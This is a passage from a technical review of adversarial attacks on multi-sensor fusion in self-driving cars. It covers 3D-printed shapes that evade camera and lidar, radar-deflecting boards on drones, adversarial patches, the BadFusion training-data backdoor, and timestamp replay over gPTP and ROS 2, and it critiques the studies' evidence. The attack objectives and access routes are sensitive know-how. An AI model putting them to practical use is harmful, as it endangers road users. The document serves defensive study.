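The frustum attack leaves the camera image untouched and depends on a real car already being in it. An attacker who corrupts every sensor doesn't need that car. If camera and lidar both miss an obstacle, or both report one that isn't there, the fusion step receives no contradicting evidence. Making the errors match is difficult because stickers change an object's colours but barely affect its lidar points, and separate attacks on each sensor require precise timing.

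### An object shaped so that both sensors miss it

Cao and colleagues looked for a single change that would affect both sensors and chose shape. A dent in a traffic cone, for example, moves the cone's lidar points and alters its appearance in the camera image. Their attack, MSF-ADV, starts with a digital model of an ordinary object and shifts the corners of its surface mesh until both detectors miss it. An attacker can then 3D-print the altered object. They presented the attack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2021.

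The optimisation looks for the altered shape S′ that minimises

E_t [ Lₐ(t(S′)) + λ · L_r(S′, S) ]

while no corner moves more than a distance ε along any axis. S is the original object. For rule-based fusion, the adversarial loss Lₐ is the sum of two confidence scores, one from the lidar network and one from the camera network. The second loss, L_r, penalises rough surfaces, which are hard to print and look odd, and shapes that extend below the road. The weight λ balances the two losses. E_t is an average over random shifts and rotations t, which makes the object harder to detect from many positions instead of just one.

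Apollo's fusion rules have no gradient, so Cao and colleagues attack the camera and lidar networks that feed those rules. Fooling both networks is also a stricter goal than fooling the fused output, since no matching or priority rule can restore an object that neither network detects.

Gradient descent calculates how a tiny movement of each corner would change the loss, then moves the corners to reduce it. Every step from shape to loss must therefore respond smoothly to small changes, and two steps do not. One is the sensing. Printing a new object and driving past it for each of about a thousand rounds is impractical, so Cao and colleagues simulate the lidar points and the camera image with differentiable rendering software. The calibration keeps the object in the same place in both.

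The other step is the lidar grid. Apollo's lidar networks summarise the points in each cell, for example by their number or mean height. A small movement of a point usually changes nothing in its cell's count, until the point crosses the edge and the count jumps. Cao and colleagues replace this yes-or-no membership with a soft value. In its simplest form it is

s = (1 − d₁/L) · (1 − d₂/W) · (1 − d₃/H)

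where d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the point's distances from the cell's centre along the three axes, and L, W and H are the cell's dimensions. In a cell of side 1, a point 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 from the centre gets 0.8 · 0.7 · 0.9 = 0.504, and seven neighbouring cells share the rest. The correct value is 1, so an object optimised this way might fail against the real grid. Cao and colleagues therefore replace each distance with a steep but smooth curve:

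d = L/2 + (L/2) · tanh( μ · (|u₁ − u₂| − L/2) )

Here u₁ and u₂ are the positions of the point and the cell's centre along one axis. With a large μ, d is close to 0 inside the cell and close to L outside it, so s is near 1 or 0 but still has a slope. The attack's success depended more on μ than on any other setting tested.

### Results in recorded scenes

Cao and colleagues tested four pairs of detectors, combining the lidar network of Apollo 2.5 or 5.5 with either Apollo's camera network or YOLO v3, the camera detector in Autoware. They rendered each type of object 7 m ahead of the vehicle, roughly the braking distance at 40 km/h, in 100 KITTI scenes chosen because the detectors always found the unaltered version. An attempt succeeded only if both networks missed the altered object.

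Altered traffic cones and benches succeeded in every scene, and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in succeeded in 91% to 97%. Random dents of similar size succeeded in 8% of scenes. A genetic algorithm, which searches without gradients, succeeded in 9% after twice as many trials. The limit ε was 2 cm, but the cone still succeeded in 76% of scenes with a limit of 0.5 cm. In a survey of 105 people, respondents generally considered the altered cone as innocent-looking as the original.

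The average success rate stayed above 95% between 5 and 35 m from the vehicle. Toy cars optimised for one pair of detectors fooled the other pairs about 75% of the time, so an attacker may not need the exact model in the target vehicle. But the pairs share components, and all come from two open-source systems.

### A printed cube, a miniature road and a simulated collision

The physical tests covered less. Early in the project, Cao and colleagues drove a lidar-equipped vehicle around a full-size printed cube. Apollo's lidar network detected the cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. This test had no camera component.

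After losing access to the vehicle, the researchers built a miniature road with a printed cone at about one-seventh scale. They recorded it with a phone camera and a small lidar, then scaled up the lidar points. At 18 of 20 positions, neither network detected the altered cone, while the ordinary cone went undetected at only one. At real scale, the cone would have been 3 to 3.5 m from the sensors, less than half the braking distance used in the KITTI tests. The printed shape therefore still works against real sensors at close range, but the test did not include an approach at road speed.

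Cao and colleagues tested the altered cone in the LGSVL simulator, with Apollo 5.0 driving along a single lane at 30 km/h. Apollo stopped for an ordinary cone in all 100 runs and hit the altered one in all 100. In the logs, neither network detected the altered cone in any frame. The runs differed only through simulator randomness and message delays, so they repeat one scenario many times. Hitting a light plastic cone would do little harm by itself, so the danger depends on what an attacker puts inside or behind it.

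Simple defences only partly helped. Smoothing the camera and lidar inputs cut the cone's success rate to 66% without harming normal detection, and retraining YOLO v3 on altered benches cut the bench's rate to 69%. Attackers who know about such smoothing can often design around it. Cao and colleagues did not test that case or a feature-level fusion model. They discuss adding radar as another defence, although an object's shape can affect radar echoes too.

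### Hiding a car from radar as well

An automotive radar reports an object when the energy of its echo exceeds a threshold that the software estimates from background noise. A very low threshold would cause constant false alarms from trees and lamp posts. A smooth metal surface reflects radar waves much as a mirror reflects light, so a tilted one can send them away from the receiver. It can hide a car without covering all of it, because it only has to bring the car's echo below the threshold.

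Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, combined this effect with attacks on the other two sensors. They used small boards with a metal surface and a printed colour pattern. The metal deflects the radar, the pattern misleads the camera detector, and the boards add or block lidar points in places where the lidar detector is sensitive. For a system that merges finished detections, the optimisation minimises

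M_camera + M_lidar + M_radar + αN + βA

where each M is one sensor's confidence that the car is there, N is the number of boards and A is their total area. The weights α and β keep the boards few and small. The radar detector has no confidence score, so Zhu and colleagues derive one from the echo's strength f at the car's true distance and the threshold f_t:

M_radar = 1 / (1 + exp(f_t − f))

The boards' positions strongly affect all three sensors, while size and angle matter little to the lidar detector. The method therefore chooses positions first, then adjusts angles and colours, and finally cuts away parts that contribute little. On 100 KITTI scenes with simulated radar, it hid the car in 94% of cases, compared with 1% when the positions were random.

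In the main test, Zhu and colleagues drove a real car with a lidar, a camera and a radar towards another car, from 30 m away to 5 m, at two locations. Two drones each held a board, and the boards had a combined area of about a quarter of a square metre. In a separate test, they fixed the boards to the target car and disguised them as an advertisement and part of a roof sign. The table shows recall, here the share of frames in which each sensor's detector found the target car.

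| Detector | Before drone test (343 frames) | Boards on drones (351 frames) | Before advertising test (161 frames) | Boards as advertising (138 frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Camera | 0.99 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Radar | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Any of the three | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | not reported |

The last row applies the hardest rule for the attacker, where one detection by any sensor is enough. Even so, the attack succeeded in 90% of frames in the drone test. It still worked despite modest errors in the boards' positions and angles, so ordinary drones could hold them steadily enough. A passing vehicle had little effect on the results.

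Most of the remaining detections came late. Beyond 15 m no sensor detected the car, and between 10 and 5 m at least one did in 24% of frames. Zhu and colleagues argue that trackers would discard such scattered detections as false alarms. They also argue that this range is too close, but that depends on speed. A vehicle that brakes hard, at 8 m/s², with no reaction time can stop within 10 m from about 45 km/h. The researchers drove at no more than 32 km/h in their speed tests, so a vehicle that braked this hard as soon as it detected the car at 10 m could have stopped.

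Zhu and colleagues then fed the perception results into Apollo's planning module. The planned drive ended 8 m before the target car without the attack, but in a collision at both locations with it. This links real sensor data to a driving decision, which Cao and colleagues did not manage for both sensors together. However, the real car was not driving itself, and the attacker knew the detection models and had optimised the boards for the chosen locations.

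### Whether a third sensor helps

Zhu and colleagues also used the KITTI scenes to test an earlier attack on camera-lidar fusion, which places a printed object on the target car's roof. It reduced camera recall to 0.01 and lidar recall to 0.51, but the radar still detected every car, so the attack never succeeded under the any-sensor rule. Radar can stop an attack designed for two sensors if the fusion step accepts a detection from radar alone. However, the same rule would also accept every false object that any one sensor detects.

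Learned fusion models do not follow such a rule. Zhu and colleagues adapted the boards to six of these models, all of which found every target car without the attack. They then estimated how much each model relies on each sensor by changing only the boards' positions, colours or angles and measuring how far the model's final confidence moved. They treated these as changes to the lidar, camera and radar evidence respectively. For comparison, the table includes Weighted Box Fusion, which merges finished detections.

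| Model | Type of fusion | Recall under attack | Lidar share | Camera share | Radar share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | feature-level | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.19 | no radar |
| RadarNet | feature-level | 0.02 | 0.90 | no camera | 0.10 |
| CRFNet | feature-level | 0.04 | no lidar | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| LFusion | feature-level | 0.00 | no lidar | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN | cascaded | 0.00 | no lidar | 0.01 | 0.99 |
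| HD-FPNet | cascaded | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Weighted Box Fusion | decision-level | not in this test | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Nearly all of RRPN's measured dependence is on radar, which shows how little a second sensor may contribute. The lidar shares are probably too high, because moving the boards also strongly affected camera and radar in Zhu and colleagues' measurements. This does not affect the comparison of camera and radar within RRPN or CRFNet. Weighted Box Fusion had the most even shares, which fits Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker must corrupt all three of its sensors.

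### A phantom in the image and the point cloud

*Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, April 2026) proposed an attack that makes camera and lidar both report an object that does not exist. An infrared projector would create a false pedestrian or car in the camera image while another device spoofed the matching lidar points. The attacker would need a good estimate of the vehicle's calibration to make the false points project onto the false pixels. Both signals would also have to arrive in the same fusion cycle.

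Khan and Hasan inserted the expected effects into KITTI recordings without building any of this hardware. They copied cars and pedestrians from some scenes into 400 others, each as an image patch and a cluster of lidar points at matching positions 20 to 40 m ahead. An attempt succeeded if the detector reported the right class in the right place with a confidence above 0.5. Attempts succeeded for 176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians (85.5% overall).

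The detector, however, was a pre-trained PointPillars, which is designed to process only lidar points. Khan and Hasan describe an early-fusion pipeline like PointPainting, but they don't name an image network or mention a version of PointPillars trained to accept image features. If they used the standard PointPillars, the image patches did not influence any of the 342 detections. In the caption of one illustration, they attribute the phantom pedestrian to the injected point cloud alone.

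Even if image features did reach the detector, the experiment could not show what they contributed, because the paper reports no run without the image patch. If the same lidar points alone had produced about 342 detections, the patch would have made no difference. If they had produced fewer, the drop would have measured the patch's effect. A run with the patch shifted to one side would have tested whether the two signals must line up. Without these comparisons, the 85.5% figure shows only how often the detector recognised lidar points copied from real objects. A good detector should recognise most of them, and some of the 58 misses may be its ordinary errors.

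The pedestrian scores are also weaker than Khan and Hasan suggest when they call them well above typical thresholds. The median score of the successful pedestrian phantoms was 0.56, so half of them scored between 0.5, the minimum to count as a success, and 0.56. The median for cars was higher, at 0.79.

The idea is still plausible, because if an attacker could imitate a pedestrian perfectly in both camera and lidar data, a system that relies only on those two sensors would have no basis for rejecting it. Most of the fusion models Hallyburton and colleagues tested rejected false lidar cars on bare road. Adding a matching image patch to that test would show how much a false camera signal changes the result, but *Cross-Modal Phantom* does not include such a comparison.

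The survey by Khan and colleagues, which shares two of its three authors with *Cross-Modal Phantom*, reports an earlier version of the experiment. In a single scene, PointPillars scored an inserted pedestrian at 0.74 and a real car at 0.43. The survey calls PointPillars a fusion model when describing this experiment, but lists it in the background section among algorithms for systems that use only laser data.

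Khan and colleagues are more cautious about the physical attack. Filters in automotive cameras block much of the infrared light, and a projector strong enough to get past them can saturate the image instead of producing a recognisable figure. Sunlight and dust would blur the projection. They also estimate that the two signals must be synchronised to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds, because the vehicle's motion would otherwise shift the false points relative to the false image.

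### Few studies of fusion and little physical testing

The same survey shows roughly how much research supports claims about fusion attacks. Khan and colleagues selected 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, published between 2019 and 2025. They classify 41 as attacks that alter sensor inputs, 7 as attacks on processing and 6 as attacks on fusion; some fall into more than one group. Of the seven studies that involve multi-sensor systems, two concern how a vehicle estimates its own position and five concern object detection, including those by Cao and colleagues, Hallyburton and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues. Most of the 48 studies cover attacks on a single sensor and its detector.

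Khan and colleagues write that only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests. Their summary table seems to list real-world conditions for more, so the figure may depend on what they count as a test. A physical test may also cover only part of an attack. For example, Cao and colleagues recorded the printed cube with lidar alone. Khan and colleagues found no study of attacks that degrade perception gradually over months or years.

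Researchers have practical reasons to avoid studying attacks on fusion. They have to alter several sensor streams at once, and carmakers rarely disclose how their systems combine sensor data. Common simulators do not model infrared projection or the timing of lidar pulses, and road tests require a closed track, safety drivers and an instrumented car. Khan and colleagues also blame the lack of research on a widespread assumption that redundancy provides security. Sixteen of the 48 studies propose fusion-based defences, often without testing them against the attack in question.

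## Printed patches that change a fused detection

The boards in Zhu and colleagues' tests had to fool every sensor, but Cheng and colleagues hid objects by attacking only the camera, while the lidar data stayed correct. They used an adversarial patch, a printed pattern optimised to make a model err when a camera captures it. Unlike the writing on a road sign, the pattern means nothing to people. It is also much cheaper than a laser spoofer or a 3D-printed object.

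A printed patch can change a fused detection through the camera, even though fusion models rely more on lidar for 3D detection. When Cheng and colleagues randomised some of the pixels or some of the lidar points, the models lost considerably more accuracy from the lidar changes. But random noise mainly tests how well a model copes with missing information, whereas a patch adds misleading information that the attacker has chosen.

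In a first trial, Cheng and colleagues put an ordinary patch on the road in one nuScenes frame. The patch did not affect the fusion model DeepInteraction, but it made BEVFusion-PKU miss the objects near it. (BEVFusion-PKU is a different model from Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion, which Cheng and colleagues call BEVFusion-MIT.) An attacker therefore has to know which parts of the image a given model is sensitive to.

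### A learned map of sensitive areas

Optimising a separate patch for every part of the image would take too long. Cheng and colleagues instead optimise a perturbation p that covers the whole image, together with a mask M that sets how much of it shows at each position:

x′ = x · (1 − M) + p · M

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one. Where M is 0 the image stays as it was, and where M is 1 the perturbation replaces it. The optimisation minimises

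L_adv + λ · L_mask

The adversarial loss L_adv is the mean squared detection score, which falls as objects disappear from the detector's output. L_mask is the mean square of the mask values, and λ sets the relative weight of the two losses. The mask values therefore stay high only where the perturbation lowers the detection scores enough to offset the increase in L_mask.

A simplified case with a single block of pixels shows the trade-off. Suppose the perturbation lowers L_adv by k · M and the mask penalty adds M². The total is lowest at M = k/2, so a sensitive block with k = 1.6 gets M = 0.8, and an insensitive one with k = 0.1 gets M = 0.05. In a real network the effect is not linear and the blocks influence one another, so the calculation takes 2,000 rounds, or about 1.2 hours per scene.

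The finished mask is a heatmap of sensitivity. Cheng and colleagues call a model object-sensitive if the average mask value inside the boxes of detected objects is more than three times the average outside them, and globally sensitive otherwise. They do not report how close each model came to the threshold, but the heatmaps look clearly different. The sensitive areas cover the whole scene, including the road, in both BEVFusion models. They lie mostly on vehicles and pedestrians in the other four fusion models and in BEVFormer, a camera-only model included for comparison.

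Common tools for explaining a detector's decision also produce heatmaps, but these highlight what the model attends to, which is mostly the objects, so they could easily miss a vulnerable stretch of road. Cheng and colleagues checked their own maps by optimising small patches for a single image. Consistent with their maps, a patch on the road affected only BEVFusion-PKU, and a patch on two pedestrians affected both BEVFusion-PKU and DeepInteraction.

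### One patch on the road, another on the target

The two main experiments each used one nuScenes scene. In the first, the recording vehicle was waiting at a traffic light, and software inserted a 2 by 2.5 m patch into the images as if it lay on the road 7 m ahead. Cheng and colleagues optimised the patch on the first 245 frames and tested it on the other 245. Traffic and pedestrians changed between the two sets, so the patch also had to hide objects it had not been optimised for.

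In the second experiment, the patch covered about a ninth of the rear of a car driving ahead, and the goal was to hide only that car. The table gives mAP for all objects in the road experiment and the target car's average detection score in the second.

| Model | Sensitive area | mAP, no patch | mAP, patch on road | Target score, no patch | Target score, patch on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
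| BEVFusion-PKU | whole scene | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | whole scene | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | objects | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | objects | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | objects | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | objects | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | objects | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

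The road patch severely degraded both BEVFusion models and barely affected the others. In BEVFusion-MIT, pedestrian detection declined most, with average precision falling from 0.989 to 0.337. In BEVFusion-PKU, average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242.

The patch on the target worked on all six fusion models. The car's average score across the models fell from 0.728 to 0.156, well below the 0.3 that Cheng and colleagues require for a valid detection. Because these are averages, some frames may still have exceeded 0.3. Detection of other objects hardly changed.

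TransFusion's score fell by 89%, almost as much as that of BEVFormer, which has no lidar. The camera input suppressed the detection of a car that appeared correctly in the lidar data, an example of modality dominance, even though the camera adds little to TransFusion's accuracy on unaltered data.

Lidar seems to protect better against weaker changes to the image. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023) applied a small perturbation to the camera images. BEVFusion lost 10.0 points and BEVFormer lost 30.6 on the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in properties such as position and size. A patch covers far fewer pixels but can change them without limit, and an attacker can concentrate the whole effect on one car.

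The test conditions favoured the attacker. Cheng and colleagues assume a white-box attacker who has already recorded the intersection, or followed the target car, with a camera and a lidar. The test frames came from the same recordings as the frames used to optimise the patches, so the experiments do not show whether a patch made for one intersection would work at another.

All the attacks aimed to hide objects. According to *SABER* (2025), earlier researchers had optimised a poster to make camera-only detectors report false objects when it was placed on the ground. Cheng and colleagues did not try this on a fusion model, whose lidar would show bare road where the poster lay.

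### How close the vehicle has to be

The road patch works only at short range. In a separate test on BEVFusion-PKU with a larger patch, mAP fell by 59% to 71% when the patch was 7 to 9 m away, by 9% at 9.5 m, and by almost nothing at 10 m. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a more distant patch fills too few pixels. But moving a flat patch from 9 to 9.5 m shrinks its area in the image by only about 15%, so size alone hardly explains why the effect weakens so suddenly.

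The effect also varied oddly between object classes. With the patch at 8 m, average precision for cars and other large vehicles fell by 84%. At 8.5 m it fell by only 3%, but the model missed every bicycle. Turning the patch up to 15 degrees either way still cut mAP by roughly half or more.

A vehicle approaching from farther away would normally detect the pedestrians before the patch had any effect. Braking hard at 8 m/s², it could stop within 9 m from about 43 km/h. The danger is therefore greatest when a vehicle that was waiting at the intersection or moving slowly drives towards people its software no longer detects. Cheng and colleagues describe much the same situation.

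A patch on the target works from farther away if it is large enough. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a 1 by 1 m patch lowered DeepInteraction's score for the car from 0.711 to 0.074 at 5 m and from 0.655 to 0.146 at 15 m. A 0.5 by 0.5 m patch worked almost as well at 5 m but had very little effect at 15 m, where the score was still 0.626. The same patch covers a ninth as many pixels at three times the distance.

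### Image encoders and other defences

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to the image encoder, the network that turns pixels into features. Both BEVFusion models use the Swin Transformer. Its self-attention combines information from distant parts of an image, so a pattern on the road can alter the features of a pedestrian several metres away. TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and BEVFormer use ResNet encoders, which are convolutional networks that mostly combine neighbouring pixels, so the effect of a patch stays more local.

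To test this explanation, Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a ResNet encoder and kept the rest of the design the same. The new heatmap was more concentrated on objects, which supports the explanation. They recommend ResNet as the safer choice, but they did not report using a road patch to attack the retrained model, or the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

Other parts of a model may matter too. For example, TransFusion's Gaussian mask limits the search for image features to the area around each candidate object, which could also make the model less sensitive to the road. A ResNet encoder offers no protection against a patch on the target itself. In the experiment with patches on the target, TransFusion had the largest relative drop of any model except the camera-only BEVFormer.

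In their first preprint, Cheng and colleagues also tested five filters that alter the camera image before detection, without retraining the model: JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, median blurring, random noise, and an autoencoder (a network that reconstructs its input). Stronger filtering made the patch on the target car less effective but also worsened normal detection. At settings that left normal detection largely intact, the attack still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Such filters work best on faint changes to pixels, whereas a patch is a bold pattern designed to survive printing and changes in light. Certified defences aim to guarantee a correct result against every patch of a given size, but none of these filters provides that guarantee.

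Another approach is to train the fusion step to detect a source that is inconsistent with the others. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* proposed this in 2021 as odd-one-out learning. In 2D object detection on KITTI, the method improved robustness to an attack on one source by 19.7% to 48.2% over earlier methods, and it was also effective against attackers who knew about the defence. Cheng and colleagues did not test this kind of training, so it is unclear how much it would help a BEV model that locates objects in 3D.

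### Thirty photographs with lidar data from another scene

For the physical test, Cheng and colleagues printed a road patch optimised against BEVFusion-PKU. They asked three people to stand where pedestrians had stood in a nuScenes recording, and photographed them with a smartphone on a tripod, with and without the patch. The photographs replaced the front camera images in 30 recorded frames. The lidar data and the images from the other cameras came from the original recording.

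Without the patch, the average pedestrian score was 0.672, compared with 0.673 in the original images, so replacing the images had almost no effect by itself. With the patch, the score fell to 0.217, and each of the three people averaged below 0.3. In a repeat test at a different time of day, the score fell from 0.663 to 0.253. In a CARLA simulation of the same kind of attack at an intersection, using pedestrians not included in the optimisation, average precision for pedestrians fell by 53% to 66%, depending on the time of day.

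The photographs show that the pattern still works when printed and photographed, but no lidar scanned the printed patch or the three people. A flat sheet barely changes the shape of the road, but it could reflect laser pulses differently from asphalt, and some models use reflectance as an input. A full test would record camera and lidar data together from a vehicle driving towards the patch and feed the detections to a tracker, which might keep tracking a pedestrian through several missed frames. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the attack on a complete autonomous vehicle, citing cost and safety.

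The researchers printed only the road patch. The patch on the target, which worked on all six fusion models, has been tested only in altered recordings and simulation.

The results also do not transfer directly to Apollo or Autoware, which Cheng and colleagues describe as using decision-level fusion. In such systems, a patch affects only the camera's detections, and the outcome depends on how much weight the system gives them. If the lidar detector still finds the car, the system could detect the disagreement but would then have to select which sensor to rely on.

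### BEV models attacked through one sensor or both

In *Probing Vulnerabilities of Vision-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on the camera alone with attacks on both camera and lidar, working entirely in the CARLA simulator. To attack the camera, they put an optimised patch on each target. To attack the lidar, they placed an object on the target's roof or surface and optimised its shape with the MSF-ADV method of Cao and colleagues. Most of their attacks were white-box.

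| Model | Inputs | Attack | mAP, cars | mAP, pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | camera, one frame | none | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| BEVDet | camera, one frame | camera | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BEVDet4D | camera, several frames | camera, latest frame only | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| BEVDet4D | camera, several frames | camera, all frames | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DAL | camera and lidar | camera, all frames | 0.20 | 0.13 |
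| DAL | camera and lidar | camera and lidar | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that an attack succeeds completely when it reaches every input a model uses, and only partly when some input remains correct. BEVDet4D, which combines features from the current and previous frames, fits this conclusion. It still made some correct detections when an attack changed only the current frame.

The evidence on lidar is weaker. There is no score for DAL without an attack, so we can't tell how much the camera attack reduced its accuracy. If DAL scored about as well as BEVDet on unaltered data, the attack had almost no effect. There is also no test that altered only the lidar data. Doing so might have reduced DAL's score to zero, in which case the patch would have contributed nothing.

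The study nevertheless argues that additional sensors increase vulnerability because they give an attacker more inputs to alter. *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu, 2025), the final report of the same project, concludes that even fusion models show limited resilience. The figures support a narrower claim, because DAL failed when both inputs were false but still detected objects when only the camera images were false. The camera-only models detected nothing in that second case.

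Yang and colleagues also tested whether an attack carries over to an unknown model. Patterns optimised on BEVDet4D lowered BEVFormer's mAP from 0.24 to 0.07 for cars and from 0.13 to 0.03 for pedestrians. This suggests that an attacker may not need the exact model in the vehicle, or even one with a similar architecture. The abstract reports a similar result for BEVFusion, but the paper gives no figures for it.

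In a final simulation, the attack hid a car travelling at 8 m/s, and the vehicle behind it accelerated and hit it. The simulation used a simple planner that accelerated the vehicle to 16 m/s whenever the detector reported no obstacle within 20 m. The result shows how a missed detection can lead to a crash, but not how often crashes would happen with a planner that keeps track of recently detected cars.

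### Backdoors in the training data

A patch exploits weaknesses that a model already has. In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates the weakness by adding training examples that pair a chosen mark, the trigger, with a false label. The trained model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input.

Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *BadFusion*, a study led from Clemson University, planted such backdoors in camera-lidar models by altering only the images and the labels. Training then minimises

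Σ L(f(lidar, image with trigger), false box) + Σ L(f(lidar, image), true box)

where f is the detector and L measures the error in its output. The first sum covers the poisoned examples and the second the clean ones. The lidar data are correct in both, so the model learns to disregard them whenever the trigger is present. The attacker does not need to know the model or control its training, but must be able to change part of the dataset.

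Fusion gives some accidental protection against ordinary triggers. Models such as MVX-Net use image features only at pixels that a lidar point hits, and these pixels differ from frame to frame. The detector therefore gets only a few scattered samples of a complicated pattern, and they rarely look the same twice. Chaturvedi and colleagues place the trigger where lidar points are densest and make it a single colour, so that all samples of it look alike. Even there, a 15 by 15 pixel trigger usually has only 25 to 35 of its 225 pixels matched to lidar points.

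The attacker has no access to the victim's lidar data at the time of the attack, so a second network predicts the dense area from the camera image. Using this prediction instead of the actual lidar data lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points.

The main test used KITTI cars that a clean model detects easily. In the poisoned examples, the labelled boxes were 75% smaller than the real ones, and an attempt counted as a success if the trigger made the predicted box smaller. If the box of a 4 m long car shrank by 75% in every dimension around its centre, the rear of the car would appear 1.5 m farther away. For each model, the table compares BadFusion with the most successful of three earlier attacks.

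| Model | mAP, clean model | mAP, backdoored model without trigger | mAP, backdoored model with trigger | Attack success rate | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net | 93.75 | 88.65 | 3.05 | 95.28% | 49.49% |
| Focals Conv-F | 94.83 | 95.13 | 28.00 | 90.54% | 7.89% |
| EPNet | 94.38 | 95.65 | 8.30 | 92.44% | 95.45% |

On MVX-Net, the earlier attacks often made the model draw small boxes with or without the trigger, which a developer would notice in ordinary testing. The exception is EPNet, on which one of the earlier attacks did slightly better than BadFusion. EPNet interpolates image features around each lidar point, so a trigger can influence the result through neighbouring pixels.

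Chaturvedi and colleagues also made cars disappear from MVX-Net's output. Training the model with the labels deleted did not produce this effect, so they moved the labelled boxes to half or double the real distance. The car then disappeared in 94.74% of cases with the half-distance boxes and 89.93% with the double-distance boxes.

Standard defences had little effect. Adding noise to the images or compressing them left the attack's success rate at about 95%. Strong regularisation followed by fine-tuning, which is meant to move the model away from what it learned from the poisoned data, left it at 93%. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that no existing defence had been designed for this attack.

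The attack assumes extensive access to the training data. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe the number of poisoned samples as small, but they poisoned 15% of the training data in most tests and 20% in others, and reported no tests at lower rates. A company that checks labels against its own lidar data might notice so many boxes of the wrong size.

The triggers were also digital. Chaturvedi and colleagues propose putting a sticker on a car, but the sticker's size in the image would change as the car approached. That may not be a serious obstacle, since a model trained with 15-pixel triggers still shrank at least 90% of boxes when the trigger measured between 10 and 50 pixels. A sticker with a few details in other colours, such as an emoji, lowered the success rate to 79.51%. The attack can also fail when too few lidar points fall on the sticker, or when two cars overlap in the image and the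 model changes the wrong car's box.

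## Delayed sensor data with false timestamps

In DejaVu, an attack that Shahriar and colleagues published in 2025, some camera images and lidar point clouds are older than their timestamps indicate. Every image and point cloud is still a genuine recording from the vehicle's own sensors, whereas a printed patch or a false lidar point changes what a sensor measures.

The attack exploits the synchroniser, the program that pairs camera frames with lidar scans by their timestamps. Vehicle cameras typically record 30 to 60 frames per second and lidars 10 to 20, so the timestamps rarely match exactly. The synchroniser therefore accepts the closest pair, with timestamps t_C and t_L, if

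|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ

In the test network of Shahriar and colleagues, the tolerance τ was 100 ms. Suppose a camera frame has the timestamp 200 ms and the matching lidar scan has the timestamp 206 ms. An attacker takes the previous scan, from 106 ms, and resends it with the timestamp 201 ms. The synchroniser selects this copy because its timestamp is only 1 ms from the camera frame's, although the real gap is 94 ms. The tolerance limits only the gap between timestamps, so the copied scan could be several seconds old.

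### A shared clock, honest timestamps and authentic messages

Shahriar and colleagues identify three assumptions behind this pairing. One is that all the computers in the vehicle share a correct clock. On automotive Ethernet, the computers synchronise their clocks through a protocol called gPTP, in which all devices follow the one that advertises the best clock. The protocol has no built-in cryptographic authentication, so a malicious device can claim to have the best clock and set the time for the whole network.

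The pairing also depends on each sensor's computer reporting the true capture time. An attacker who has taken over that computer can attach any timestamp to genuine data.

Finally, the synchroniser does not check that a message comes from the sensor it names. Autoware and many other driving systems exchange messages through ROS 2, a robotics software framework that does not verify senders by default. A program with access to the network can record lidar scans and resend them later as if they came from the lidar.

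Each of these attacks requires access to the vehicle's internal network, which an attacker might get through the diagnostic port, a flaw in the infotainment system, a software update or a compromised supplier. The attacker would then have to study the sensors and the network. This is much harder than placing a patch by the road. An attacker who controls the lidar's computer could also alter the point cloud itself, which may seem more direct.

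Shahriar and colleagues argue that existing defences would accept genuine old scans. For example, checking whether an object moves in a way that suits its class would reveal nothing wrong, because the movements in the scans are real. They did not test those defences. An attacker who takes over the clock also doesn't need to control any sensor.

### Detection with one late lidar frame

Shahriar and colleagues measured the effect on object detection by delaying the camera stream, the lidar stream or both by one to five frames in recorded data. They used KITTI data to test MVX-Net and nuScenes data to test BEVFusion, which combines features in a bird's-eye view. The table gives average precision when the lidar is one frame late and the camera is on time.

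| Model and dataset | Object class | No delay | Lidar one frame late |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVX-Net, KITTI | cars | 84.1 | 9.7 |
| MVX-Net, KITTI | pedestrians | 87.6 | 34.2 |
| MVX-Net, KITTI | cyclists | 73.2 | 32.9 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | cars | 88.8 | 30.5 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | pedestrians | 88.1 | 57.2 |
| BEVFusion, nuScenes | motorcycles | 75.9 | 46.6 |

Delaying the camera data had almost no effect on MVX-Net. In BEVFusion, a one-frame camera delay lowered average precision for cars by 7.4%, and longer delays lowered it only slightly more. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that lidar dominates 3D object detection.

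A scene illustrated in an earlier version of the paper by Shahriar and colleagues supports this for MVX-Net. Given an old lidar scan and a current image, the model detected a pedestrian who did not appear in the image. But this is a single scene, and the scores in the table have another possible explanation.

### How old positions affect the score

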